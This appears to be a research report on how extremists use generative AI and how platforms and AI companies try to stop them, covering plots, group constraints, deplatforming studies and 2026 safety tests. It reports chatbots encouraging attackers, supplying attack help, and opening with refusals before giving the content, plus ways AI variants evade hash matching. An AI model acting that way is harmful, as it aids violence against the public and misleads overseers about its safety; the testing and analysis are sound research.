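Encouragement can also lead people into hopeless plans. Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot assured him that he would succeed, whereas an experienced accomplice might have told him that he would probably fail. CSIS notes that many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience, carelessness or bad logistics, and that AI cannot remove these constraints. It can probably ease some of them, for example by helping a disorganized person make a list, but it can't calm his nerves during an attack. If both CSIS and Hadley are right, chatbots will lead to more attempts without making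 each one much more likely to succeed, and some of the extra attempts will still kill people.

### Lone actors and organizations

Dass told DW that some lone actors now turn to AI for the support that remote planners used to give. A chatbot can provide the advice and some of the reassurance, but it responds to questions rather than seeking people out and pressing them to act, as planners did. So for lone actors, the most likely change is that some people who have already decided on violence get further than they would have alone. The cases are consistent with this but do little to confirm it, because they would look much the same if it were false.

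Organizations need less encouragement than lone actors do, and they already have experienced people to ask. They gain from chatbots in a different way, because they can test the advice. A lone actor who follows wrong instructions may get only one attempt. A group with a camp and a chain of command can try something, drop it if it fails and teach it to others if it works, as Boko Haram's units in Nigeria reportedly did. According to DW, some researchers believe JNIM has used AI to help modify its drones. An organization can retain small improvements like these for longer than a teenager, whose knowledge is usually lost when he is arrested.

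Some supporters act without direction but learn from one another. Moonshot's researchers found Telegram channels devoted to AI, where extremists shared prompts and links to conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Lists of plots provide far more information about individuals like the French teenager than about groups like ISWAP. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that the debate conflates directed use by organizations with individual self-radicalization, and it puts most weight on self-radicalization. Juelich is more concerned about organizations. Both may be right, since they are looking at different people.

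### What would settle it

The most useful step would be to collect data on plots that did not involve AI as well as those that did. Joe Whittaker's database of Islamic State supporters in the United States included both people who had used encryption and people who had not, so he could show that encryption did not make them more successful. Researchers could do the same for chatbots by taking every known plot in several countries over several years, recording how far each one got, and comparing chatbot users with non-users of similar age and experience.

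If 20% of plotters without chatbots got as far as an attack and 30% of those with chatbots did, a study would need about 290 plots in each group to have a good chance of detecting that large difference. ICCT has twelve plots. Such a comparison could rule out a huge effect within a few years, but not a modest one like the one CSIS expects.

Investigators could learn more from individual cases by comparing the dated questions in a chatbot log with purchases, journeys and drafts, to see whether the plan changed before or after the chatbot answered. Specialists could then check whether the plotter used the advice, whether it was correct, and how long it would have taken to find the same advice through a web search. Police forces could do this in confidence and publish only the conclusion. For organizations, AI companies' records could be compared in the same way with the dates on which a group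 changed its tactics.

Police files can't show how many people gave up on a plot. Researchers could study persistence more safely with a harmless task that is long, frustrating and easy to abandon, such as repairing an unfamiliar engine. They could give half the volunteers a chatbot and the other half a search engine and a stack of manuals, then count how many finish and how many drop out. If the two groups dropped out at about the same rate, Hadley's coach would look much less important. If far more of the chatbot users were still working on the engine after a month, it would be hard to treat a chatbot as just a faster search engine.

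## What holds organizations back

A lack of skill has long constrained extremist groups. A chatbot can explain a task, but an organization still needs people who can carry it out.

### Skill

Brian Jackson, who studied how terrorist groups learn, distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A group needs both kinds but can download only explicit knowledge. A baker, for example, can download a bread recipe but has to learn by practice to feel when the dough needs more water.

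Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, distinguished *techne*, abstract technical knowledge, from *mētis*, the practical know-how that people gain from experience. He argued that the internet spreads plenty of techne but very little mētis, and he thought this was probably one reason al-Qaeda had not made better use of the internet for training.

The Islamic State's vehicle bombs are an example of how a group builds up tacit knowledge and loses it. In October 2014 the group began sending armoured suicide vehicles against Iraqi positions, at first using Humvees captured from the army. Humvees were scarce, so its workshops learned to armour ordinary cars and experimented with scooters and bulldozers. The Iraqi army had to buy missiles that cost about $250,000 each to stop the vehicles.

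Organizations struggle to learn from suicide vehicle bombings because the driver seldom survives to report what went wrong. The Islamic State solved this by giving the driver as little to do as possible. He usually arrived shortly before the attack and spent the wait with clerics, while the people who built the vehicles and coordinated the attacks survived to improve the next one. The group could therefore lose many drivers without getting worse at building vehicles. But it depended on the builders, and Broekaert and Clarke link the decline of the vehicles at Mosul to the engineers' deaths.

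A chatbot would have helped the engineers' replacements more than the internet Kenney wrote about in 2010, because it answers follow-up questions. But it can't watch someone work and point out a mistake they haven't noticed. Boko Haram's motorcyclists had advice from AI on jumping trenches, and 18 of them still died in training.

### Money and routines

The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied why some groups adopted suicide bombing and others did not. In his theory of adoption capacity, a group's ability to take up a new method depends on how much money the method requires and how far the group must reorganize to use it. Broekaert and Clarke, citing the same work, add that ties to other groups also matter, especially to groups that are trying new technology.

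Money is hardly a constraint on using AI. Twenty chatbot accounts at $20 a month each would cost a unit $4,800 a year, about a ten-thousandth of the $50 million ransom JNIM obtained.

Reorganizing around generative AI is harder than starting to use it. One supporter with a phone can start using a chatbot without changing anything, but an organization has to decide who may use it, who checks the answers and whose job changes. Boko Haram created new units for this, with help from outside trainers. Legitimate businesses find it difficult too. Wells cites an MIT study which found that 95% of generative AI pilot programmes had failed. The tools have improved a lot since he wrote in 2025, but working habits change more slowly.

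Ageing leaders could slow adoption further if they do not see what a tool is for. The Islamic State's central newsletter, al-Naba, is formulaic and sometimes hard to read, and ISKP's livelier, younger magazine was the first to give readers guidance on AI. But age alone is a weak explanation, because Boko Haram's commanders learned in workshops, and leaders who do not use chatbots themselves can order others to use them.

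### Secrecy

In *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, Jacob Shapiro describes a trade-off that every clandestine group faces. Leaders need to communicate with their members to control them, but each message or record gives the police another chance to find the group. Staying hidden also takes time away from planning attacks.

The Islamic State's media office used monthly scoring to help its leaders control distant bureaus, but the scoring also produced paperwork that American forces captured.

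AI changes both sides of this trade-off. A commander who asks a chatbot about a captured weapon does not have to message a contact abroad, so an intelligence agency has one fewer message to intercept. Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots may therefore greatly ease the trade-off.

A group that uses a hosted model cannot destroy the provider's logs as it can its own files. Boko Haram increases this risk by passing a whole faction's questions through a few people and their accounts. Anyone who could read the logs of those accounts would learn which weapons the faction had captured, which ones it could not operate and perhaps what it was planning. Former members seem to have understood some of the danger. According to HSToday, they switched accounts when one became risky to use, as well as when a company blocked one.

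Chat logs endanger a group only if someone reads them and acts. After a mass school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations but had not responded adequately. A group that knows this may accept the risk, while a more cautious one can run its own model and put up with worse answers.

### Access

Few people in some conflict areas use the internet, as the figures for Chad and Mozambique show. This limits propaganda more than it limits the group's own use of AI. An AI-made video will reach few people in a district where hardly anyone is online, however little it cost to make. The organization needs only one laptop and one connection, and fighters can pass questions to whoever has them. An open-weight model needs no connection after the group downloads it.

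The harder problem for these groups is that going online or using a phone can reveal their location. This is why al-Shabaab is so wary of phones, and why part of what looks like poor access is an effort to stay hidden.

### Belief

Jihadists condemn religious innovation (*bid'a* in Arabic), but *Understanding Salafi-Jihadist Attitudes Towards Innovation* (2021), a report from the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) in London, finds that the ban covers heretical changes to the religion, not new technology. The report draws on thousands of internal Islamic State documents, hundreds of doctrinal texts and a 575-page manual on warfare that leading members of both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda have cited.

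ICSR's *Violent Extremist Innovation* (2021) describes how jihadists decide what they may use. They treat material creations, such as a phone, a knife or a car, as neutral, and may put them to new uses that do not break Islamic law. They may not do this with civilisational creations, such as an ornamental crucifix, which express a particular religion or view of life.

Generative AI is hard to place under this rule. It is software, like a phone's operating system, but its developers trained it on a vast amount of other people's writing and pictures, much of which expresses worldviews that jihadists reject. Supporters objected to the training data for this reason in the 2024 argument over the Moscow bulletin. They also worried about the ban on images of living beings, which rests on several reported sayings of Muhammad and which Muslims interpret differently.

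Religious scruples changed what supporters produced but did not stop them from producing it. Blurring the newsreader's face dealt with the ban on images, and supporters used the tool even though it came from unbelievers. The supporter who switched from cartoon fighters to pictures of the flag made a similar compromise.

ISKP went much further in June 2025, when its magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, declared using AI to be *fard al-'ayn*, a duty that each Muslim must fulfil personally, like the daily prayers. Jihadist ideologues have often used the same term for fighting.

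The article began with Palestinians killed by Israel's AI-guided weapons in Gaza. It then cited the Quran's advice on handling information from doubtful sources and concluded that Muslims should use AI responsibly. Most of the rest compared commercial chatbots and their privacy. A second article listed permissible uses, including thinking up ideas for a halal business, such as modest fashion. Neither article discussed using AI for attacks, and Broekaert and Clarke found that the writers had a shallow understanding of the technology.

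Soon afterwards the publisher, Al-Azaim, withdrew the ruling and said the magazine had used the term by mistake. Some researchers think ridicule from other jihadist groups forced the retraction. But Al-Azaim left the rest of the article in circulation, and the next issue devoted another bulletin to AI. The retraction is therefore evidence that jihadists objected to making AI compulsory, but very weak evidence that they objected to using it.

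The far right objects more to technology companies than to technology itself. ICSR found that violent racists think about innovation in practical terms, as something the movement needs to survive, avoid arrest and attack the state.

Suspicion of technology companies seems to affect which model far-right users choose more than whether they use one. Open-weight models suit them because they can use the technology while rejecting the company that made it, as 4chan's users did with Meta's model.

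### Legitimacy and authenticity

The two hazards that Baele and Brace describe in VOX-Pol's report could also discourage a group from using generative AI. The legitimacy hazard is a risk for an author who hides his use of AI, while authenticity depletion can make a group seem hollow even if it never hid its use.

Baele and Brace predicted that the Islamic State would accept AI in its magazines but not in doctrine or poetry. They also expected a group that is losing ground to take more risks, so a defeated organization might use AI for work that a successful one would reserve for its scholars.

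*Voice of Khorasan* accidentally tested this prediction. Broekaert and Clarke ran the magazine's summary of its case for AI through Pangram, a detection program, which rated it as entirely AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, but if this result is right, ISKP used AI to help argue that using AI was a religious duty. The ridicule seems to have been about the ruling, and there is no sign that readers noticed who or what had written the summary.

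Anonymous boards have less authority to lose. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI engineer and YouTuber, trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board and let a bot publish its output there. The bot added tens of thousands of posts, and regular users took a long time to work out why the board had suddenly become so busy. They did not turn against AI afterwards, and the board became a place to share AI-generated racist pictures and text.

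As critics point out, the two hazards are hard to tell apart in practice, because either one would cause followers to lose interest. But they have different remedies. A cleric could avoid the legitimacy hazard by admitting that AI helped him write, whereas a group whose output is almost all synthetic would still look hollow even if it labelled every item.

A bigger weakness is the lack of evidence that either hazard has driven many supporters away from a group. Baele and Brace think that Muhammad Qasim's campaign lost legitimacy and authenticity by using deepfakes, but it also drew hundreds of millions of views. For now, the hazards better explain why a cleric would hesitate than why an organization would fail.

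### A camp and a chat network

One invented group is a jihadist insurgency with 2,000 fighters in rural camps, a chain of command and leaders who claim religious authority. A second invented group is a white-supremacist network of 400 people in several countries who know each other from chat rooms and have no leader.

| Constraint | Insurgency | Online network | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
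| Information and languages | few specialists, some foreign contacts | whatever members know | eases it greatly |
| Practical skill | has space to train and can absorb deaths | has almost nowhere to train | eases it slightly |
| Money | ransoms and local taxes | members' own pockets | eases it for media work |
| Reorganization | needs trainers, units and rules | none, since anyone can start | leaves it in place |
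| Secrecy | one log could expose a faction | each user mostly exposes himself | removes some messages but adds logs |
| Internet access | poor, though a few can share it | good | leaves it mostly in place |
| Belief | leaders can settle a dispute by order | nobody can, so members do as they like | starts new disputes |
| Reputation | leaders' religious standing is at stake | little to lose | makes it worse |

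The network will adopt AI faster for pictures, jokes and songs, since nobody has to approve them and a bad one does no harm to the network. The insurgency's supporters may be just as quick, but its official media office will be slower. But the office will have more reason than the network to use AI for translation.

Once someone has trained it, the insurgency will adopt generative AI faster than the network for repairing weapons and reviewing tactics, because it has captured equipment to ask about and officers who can order men to test the answers. The network has no such equipment. If one member uses a chatbot to plan a shooting, the others may never hear of it, in which case the network itself has not adopted the technology.

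Neither the insurgency nor the network will hurry to let AI write doctrine. The insurgency has a reputation to protect, and the network has little doctrine, although one of its anonymous members could publish an AI-written manifesto without much embarrassment.

CSIS's view that AI will let small groups do the work of large ones is convincing for propaganda. An organized attack also needs materials, practice and people who trust each other, and AI supplies none of these. If good technical advice becomes available to everyone, a group with a training camp can do more with it than 400 strangers in a chat room. AI may therefore narrow the gap between networks and organizations in propaganda while widening it in organized violence. Attacks with a knife or a car are the exception, since one person can carry them out with little skill and no organization.

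## What removal from platforms achieves

Internet companies can also obstruct extremists by deleting what they publish and closing their accounts. Extremist organizations joined social media mainly to reach strangers, so removal should be judged by whether they now reach fewer of them. By that measure, removal has worked better than its reputation suggests, at least against the Islamic State. But most of the evidence predates 2022 and therefore the widespread use of generative AI.

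### How platforms find and remove material

Suspension is the bluntest method. The company closes an account, and what the account has posted usually disappears with it.

Companies use classifiers to find accounts and posts that break their rules. These programs learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a new post is to be a violation. A classifier can catch material nobody has seen before, but on a large platform even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million posts support a terrorist group, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag 950 terrorist posts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Somebody has to tell them apart, so even a heavily automated company needs moderators who can read the languages its users post in, such as Bengali.

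Hash matching works only on files a company has already identified. The company computes a short code, called a hash, from a video it has judged to be terrorist material, and compares it with the hash of every new upload. Some hashes match only identical copies, while others also match files that look or sound very similar.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube began sharing hashes, codes that identify particular videos, so that each could recognize a video that another had identified. In June 2017 they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the shared database. Members exchange the hashes rather than the videos, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

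Since June 2022, the authorities of any EU member state have been able to order a service to remove a particular terrorist item within one hour. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The hour starts when the order arrives, so the rule does nothing about material that the authorities have not noticed. By the end of 2023, the European Commission knew of about 350 orders, far fewer than the number of items platforms remove on their own initiative.

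### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. By Facebook's account, fewer than 200 people watched it live and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The company's classifiers missed it, partly because their training data included few similar videos.

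In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so roughly 300,000 appeared on the site before they were removed. The company also found more than 800 visibly different versions and shared their hashes through GIFCT.

Matching could not start until someone had recognized the first video, and even then one copy in five got through. Blocking four in five copies works fairly well against a few dozen supporters but poorly against a crowd. Many of the people who uploaded the video presumably belonged to no organization.

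Platforms later became much faster at cutting off live broadcasts of attacks. When another white supremacist streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch cut him off less than two minutes after the shooting began. But someone had saved a copy, and according to press reports it drew more than three million views on another site before that site took it down.

### Twitter and the Islamic State

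Twitter reported that between August 2015 and the end of 2017 it suspended about 1.2 million accounts for promoting terrorism. Some Islamic State supporters and some counter-terrorism professionals called this futile because a suspended user could open a new account.

Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, checked this against a list of English-speaking supporters that one enthusiast kept in 2015 to help suspended users find one another again. The list usually held about 1,000 accounts, and Twitter removed around 1.8% of them a day. At that rate, the network would lose about two-fifths of its accounts in a month if nobody replaced them. Supporters did replace them, but the network stopped growing, which is unusual for such active users.

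Berger and Perez then tracked the four users whom Twitter had suspended most often. All four lost followers and rarely regained their earlier counts, even when they went several days without a suspension. The sample was small, and there was no comparison group. Berger and Perez acknowledge that some of the stagnation may also reflect falling enthusiasm for the Islamic State.

By 2017 the losses were much larger. Between February and early April, Maura Conway and colleagues tracked 722 pro-Islamic State Twitter accounts and 451 that supported other jihadist groups for *Disrupting Daesh*. Twitter had closed about 65% of the pro-Islamic State accounts before they were 70 days old, and more than a quarter within five days. The median pro-Islamic State account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in Berger and Morgan's 2014 census.

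That comparison is a little unfair, since the 2014 census found accounts through their connections, which favours established users. But the 2017 figures are biased in the other direction, because Twitter often closed accounts within minutes, before the researchers could add them to the sample.

The researchers also tracked 153 accounts that sent out links to the Islamic State's new releases on 3 April. All were still open at seven the next morning, and 65% were gone by midnight. But by then supporters were opening a similar number of new accounts for the next day's batch. Twitter had destroyed the community of supporters but could not stop the daily delivery of links.

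The links led to about 40 sites. Companies had taken down around 70% of the linked items by 12 April.

Twitter suspended other jihadists' accounts at a far lower rate, fewer than 1% within five days, and those accounts had 13 times as many followers as those of the Islamic State's supporters, according to Dublin City University's *Research finds social media disruption impacting on Islamic State propaganda* (2017). This is fairly good evidence that suspension caused the damage, since both groups were using the same site in the same months, but it is imperfect because the Islamic State was also losing Mosul at the time.

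Other researchers were less impressed. *Digital Decay* (2017), a George Washington University Program on Extremism study of 845,646 tweets, found that the Islamic State's decline on Twitter was real but uneven. *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that jihadist material was still widely accessible on mainstream social media in 2019. Its argument is mostly about availability. People who searched for the films could still find them, but a supporter with 14 followers could not show them to many people who weren't looking.

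### Telegram in 2018 and 2019

Europol coordinated two operations against jihadist channels on Telegram, in October 2018 and November 2019. The difference between them is probably the best evidence on what makes removal work.

Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups for CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, published in January 2021. The 2018 operation against jihadist networks on Telegram had only a modest effect, but the 2019 operation caused a deep fall in posting that had not reversed when they wrote.

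| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Posts per channel per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Supporters tried much harder to rebuild in 2019, opening nearly nine times as many channels and posting heavily in them. They failed because the removals continued after the operation ended, and a channel that lasts two weeks has little time to gain subscribers, however much supporters post in it.

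National police forces also acted offline as part of the 2019 operation, and the Islamic State's leader had died a month earlier. The suddenness of the drop in posts suggests that the removals caused it, but the data cannot separate their effect from that of the policing.

Shortly after the 2019 operation, Amarasingam's *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For* described Islamic State supporters settling into a smaller messaging app. A fellow researcher told him it felt like the early days on Telegram. ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* later called that migration a failure, and GNET describes the supporters scattering onto more obscure apps instead.

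### Removing the core of a group

In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. Both worked at Meta and had records of what individual users saw, which outside researchers lack. They sampled 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts. Because the six removals happened at different times, they could compare the audiences of organizations whose core members had already been removed with the audiences of those whose members soon would be.

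These users saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day before the removals and nearly half a post fewer afterwards, a fall of roughly a tenth. Part of the fall came from the loss of the removed members' posts, but users also saw less hate from everyone else.

The effect of removal depended on how close a person had been to the organization. People with little exposure to it saw and posted less hate. The most engaged viewers at first saw and posted more, apparently in anger, but within two months they too saw and posted less than before.

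The study covers only Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that the organizations had lost touch with their audience, since the audience would otherwise have kept posting hate. That does not quite follow, because someone who rejoins the organization on another app may post his hate there instead. Meta employees also evaluated a Meta policy with Meta's own hate-speech classifier, and outsiders cannot check the individual-level data. Apart from these limits, the study's design is the strongest in this literature.

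### Moving elsewhere

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for their own websites. The incel forum r/Incels moved in 2017, and The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved in 2020. Neither was an extremist organization, but the researchers could observe both communities before and after the move, which is rare.

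They estimated how far daily activity jumped or dropped at the time of the move, as a percentage of its earlier average.

| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per user | +31% | +123% |

Some of the Incel figures exceed 100% because that forum had been growing quickly, so its drop was larger than its average over the preceding months.

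The users who moved were already the keenest, so the last row doesn't show that moving made them keener. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched people by username across the two sites, they found that the typical person posted less after the move. Among the busiest 25% of users, activity fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Part of that drop is regression to the mean, since people chosen for an unusually busy period will probably be less busy in the next one.

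Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* found that its users then spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly. The study counted reading as well as posting, and it covered many sites instead of one successor. Counts based on posts alone probably make removal look more effective than it is.

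But Parler was a fringe site, so closing it sent people who had already left mainstream platforms to similar sites. Removal from Twitter or Facebook separates extremists from a general audience, which Parler never had.

Some groups also move to new platforms more successfully than others. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, found that a shared conspiracy theory helps a community survive a ban. Extremist movements also have strong shared beliefs, so they may move more successfully than most groups.

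Even so, groups can lose followers when they change platforms. In September 2024 neo-Nazi groups began leaving Telegram after French police arrested its chief executive and the company promised to cooperate more with the authorities, according to ISD's *Telegram's legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024). One group had more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram and, some weeks later, nearly 1,000 on its new platform.

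In *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025), the political scientist Tamar Mitts looks across platforms, using data on more than a hundred militant and hate organizations. She argues that uneven rules create havens because a group banned from a strict platform can organize and recruit on a lax one, even while the strict platform reports success. GIFCT (2026) also describes groups working across encrypted apps and mainstream sites to extend their reach.

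If Mitts is right, how strict the largest company is matters less than how much stricter it is than the most permissive one. Europol briefly narrowed that gap in 2019 by getting many companies to act together. Closing it permanently would be harder, since some small platforms can't afford moderators and a few are popular because they have none. Uniformly strict rules would also lead platforms to delete more lawful speech.

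### Fewer people, more committed

The usual objection to removal is that it leaves behind a more committed core of supporters. *Disrupting Daesh* notes that some supporters treated a suspension as a badge of honour and that the Telegram community was probably more committed than the Twitter one had been.

The followers who remain after a channel is removed can be more extreme on average, even if none of them has changed. For example, a channel might have 1,000 followers, of whom 50 are committed enough to be dangerous. After the removal, 200 people find the new channel, including 40 of the 50. The dangerous share rises from 5% to 20%, and an observer would find the new channel much more frightening. But it has 10 fewer dangerous people than the old one, and 790 fewer who were only curious.

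The serious worry is that removal makes the 40 more extreme than they would otherwise have become. The evidence is mixed. Among posts on The_Donald that mentioned its usual targets, the share that a Google program rated as severely toxic rose from about 2% to 3% after the move. The Incels showed no significant change. On Facebook, the backlash among the most engaged people faded within two months.

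No study has followed removed extremists long enough to learn whether they became more violent.

Police and intelligence services have reason to hesitate over removals because public accounts are easy to watch. Forcing a supporter from Twitter into a private chat may keep his propaganda from many strangers, but it may also end an investigator's only view of him. Still, an organization needs newcomers, and it finds them on the large platforms. Berger and Perez found that Islamic State supporters kept returning to Twitter and Facebook despite the suspensions because they thought recruitment depended on it. Their persistence strongly suggests that the suspensions deprived them of something they valued.

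### What AI-made material changes

Generative AI weakens hash matching more than it weakens the other methods. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* warns that extremists could turn one known picture or video into thousands of variants, many of which might not match the stored hash. Companies can loosen the match to catch more variants, but they will then also flag more innocent files. The 800 versions of the Christchurch video, which people made without generative AI, suggest the scale of the problem. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many AI-made variants get past matching systems.

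Platforms have no stored hash for an entirely new AI picture, just as they have none for a new video, so classifiers have to find the first copy of either. A classifier has a fair chance of detecting a generated picture of the Islamic State's flag, because the flag is still visible. Cartoons of vegetables in a caliph's army are harder to detect, but removing them is also less urgent.

Generative AI may not make suspending accounts much less effective. In the first half of 2017, 75% of the accounts Twitter suspended for terrorism had not yet posted anything. Twitter must have identified them by something other than their tweets, so better or more varied content would not have saved them. AI can fill a replacement account with material in minutes, but it can't restore the followers lost with the old one.

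Followers matter less than they used to, though. The Twitter studies measured reach by counting followers, but TikTok recommends videos, including jihadist ones, from accounts the viewer has never heard of. A suspended user who opens a new account and posts many AI-made clips might therefore regain an audience much faster than a Twitter user could in 2015. This seems a bigger threat to removal than the variants.

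Removal is irrelevant to much of the far right's use of generative AI, because the AfD and other legal parties publish a large part of the AI-made material that researchers have counted, and most of it is lawful.

### In 2026

Ayad found that individual Islamic State influencers were getting more engagement in early 2026 than ISD had recorded before. One Bengali-speaking supporter on Facebook drew 359,000 views in a month with eight snippets of official videos.

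Old weaknesses in moderation seem to explain this better than AI does, and a company could fix them without solving any new problem in AI. Ayad's team found accounts through simple keyword searches. Unaltered official Islamic State videos, which hash matching is supposed to catch, got the most engagement on Facebook when Bengali-language accounts posted them. Some Kurdish accounts also seemed to survive because moderators pay less attention to Kurdish.

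The companies have also cut their moderation staff. Ayad told 404 Media that much of the remaining work goes to outside contractors who may not recognize Islamic State material. The article attributes the group's success to the cuts, but Ayad's study lists moderation gaps as one possible cause, along with how platforms work and changes in supporters' tactics. The cuts are a plausible explanation, particularly for the accounts that stayed open for months, but nobody has isolated their effect.

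In September 2026 the secretariat of the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee warned in a report on terrorist propaganda of an "acceleration gap" between how fast groups adapt and how slowly governments make laws and policies, according to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026). The same day the secretariat's head, Natalia Gherman, told the Security Council that AI was adding speed, scale and precision to the recruitment of young people online, according to Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026).

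An official Islamic State video stays on Facebook in Bengali because too few people enforce the existing rules in less profitable languages. Facebook already forbids such videos, and the EU's one-hour removal rule has applied since 2022, so the slow pace of lawmaking does not explain the failure.

AI may help with removal. Tech Against Terrorism suggests using generative models to detect material by its meaning, especially on platforms too small to build their own systems. Using a model to moderate Bengali content costs far less than employing a team of Bengali-speaking moderators. But the model would misclassify some news reports, sermons and satire, so platforms would still need some of those moderators.

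### Testing whether removal still works

Companies' removal totals can't establish what removal achieves. Telegram reported closing about 70 Islamic State channels a day in March 2017 and 422 a day in early 2018, but the increase could reflect better enforcement or more channels. Facebook announced in 2017 that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed, it had found 99% before any user reported it. That figure excludes material Facebook never found. Outside counts have the same problem. A Tech Against Terrorism analyst told The Media Line for *Why Are Jihadist Manuals Continuing To Reach Europe?* that the organization had flagged more than 4,000 violent Islamist links in one October, but gave no total to compare them with.

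A more useful figure would be how many people saw an item before the platform removed it. In past transparency reports, Meta gave only an estimated upper limit on the share of views that went to terrorist content, about five in 10,000. On a site with billions of views a day, propaganda could stay under that limit and still get a great many views. Its share could also double without outsiders noticing, as long as it remained below the limit.

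Researchers who already count AI's share of a month's propaganda could test whether AI makes material harder to remove by also recording how long each item stays up and how many views it gets before removal. They should compare AI-made and ordinary items from the same accounts, because a suspension removes both kinds at once. If AI-made clips lasted three days and ordinary ones three hours, the worry about variants would be justified.

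Europol's next operation would be a good test of removal. Researchers could choose a set of outlets in advance, follow them on every platform for six months before and after, and compare them with similar outlets the operation left alone. They would need view counts from the companies, which the EU's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request from the largest platforms. If the outlets' combined audience recovered within a few weeks, removal would now be doing little more than moving people around. If it stayed down for a year, as it did on Telegram after 2019, generative AI would not have changed the effect of removal very much.

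## What AI companies and governments can prevent

Platforms delete propaganda after someone has made it and tried to publish it. The provider of a hosted model can act earlier by refusing to generate a propaganda poster or bomb instructions. It can also follow a person's questions over weeks, whereas a platform's moderators see only what that person publishes.

Refusal works best when a request is obviously dangerous, but many requests that help extremists are not. ISWAP's question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch was harmless by itself, and a request to translate a newsletter can look like homework. Someone who read the whole conversation might notice a threat. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).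 It would also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when the same detail is available elsewhere online.

Extremists adjust to what companies block. In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky describe jihadist AI images that largely avoid gore, which might trigger security systems, and instead often show lions, horses and masked riders. Safeguards may therefore have made this propaganda less graphic without reducing the amount of it. But Islamic State favoured lions and horses long before AI, so the makers' taste may explain much of the pattern.

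### Three tests of refusal

In 2026 three organizations tested how chatbots respond to people who seem to want to kill. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes the test that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published with CNN in March. Tech Against Terrorism published its benchmark on 1 July. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of its covert tests in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November.

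| | CCDH and CNN | Tech Against Terrorism | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 10 popular chatbots | 27 models, 23 of them open-weight | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Method | users who drop hints of violent intent | single questions, no follow-up | persistent questioning, under 12 hours each |
| What counted as failure | practical help | more help than a web search gives | a feasible attack plan |
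| Result | 8 chatbots helped in over half their answers | about a third of answers failed | all 4 failed |

The "third" in Tech Against Terrorism's result refers to answers, but ICCT's analysis of plots applies it to models, as if nine of the 27 had failed. Tech Against Terrorism's press release also mentions almost 2,500 prompts. Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark, explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that this was the total number of answers graded, or roughly 90 per model.

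The benchmark's best feature is that the testers ran equivalent web searches themselves and graded what the model added. However, the average combines very different results. Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of questions, and all of that compliance counted as uplift, the other 25 gave usable help in about 28% of their answers, which is still a high rate.

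Refusal counts can overstate how safe a model is. Tech Against Terrorism recorded full refusals in 57% of answers, but in another 15% the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third in some other categories. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so a model with published weights can rank among the safest, at least before anyone modifies it.

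Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that CCDH's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. Two chatbots helped almost every time. Only Claude consistently tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76% of its answers. The test is better evidence that chatbots are willing to help than that their help makes attackers more capable. In one example, a chatbot supplied maps of a high school campus, which a pupil planning to attack his own school would have little need for. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* also noted that the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour.

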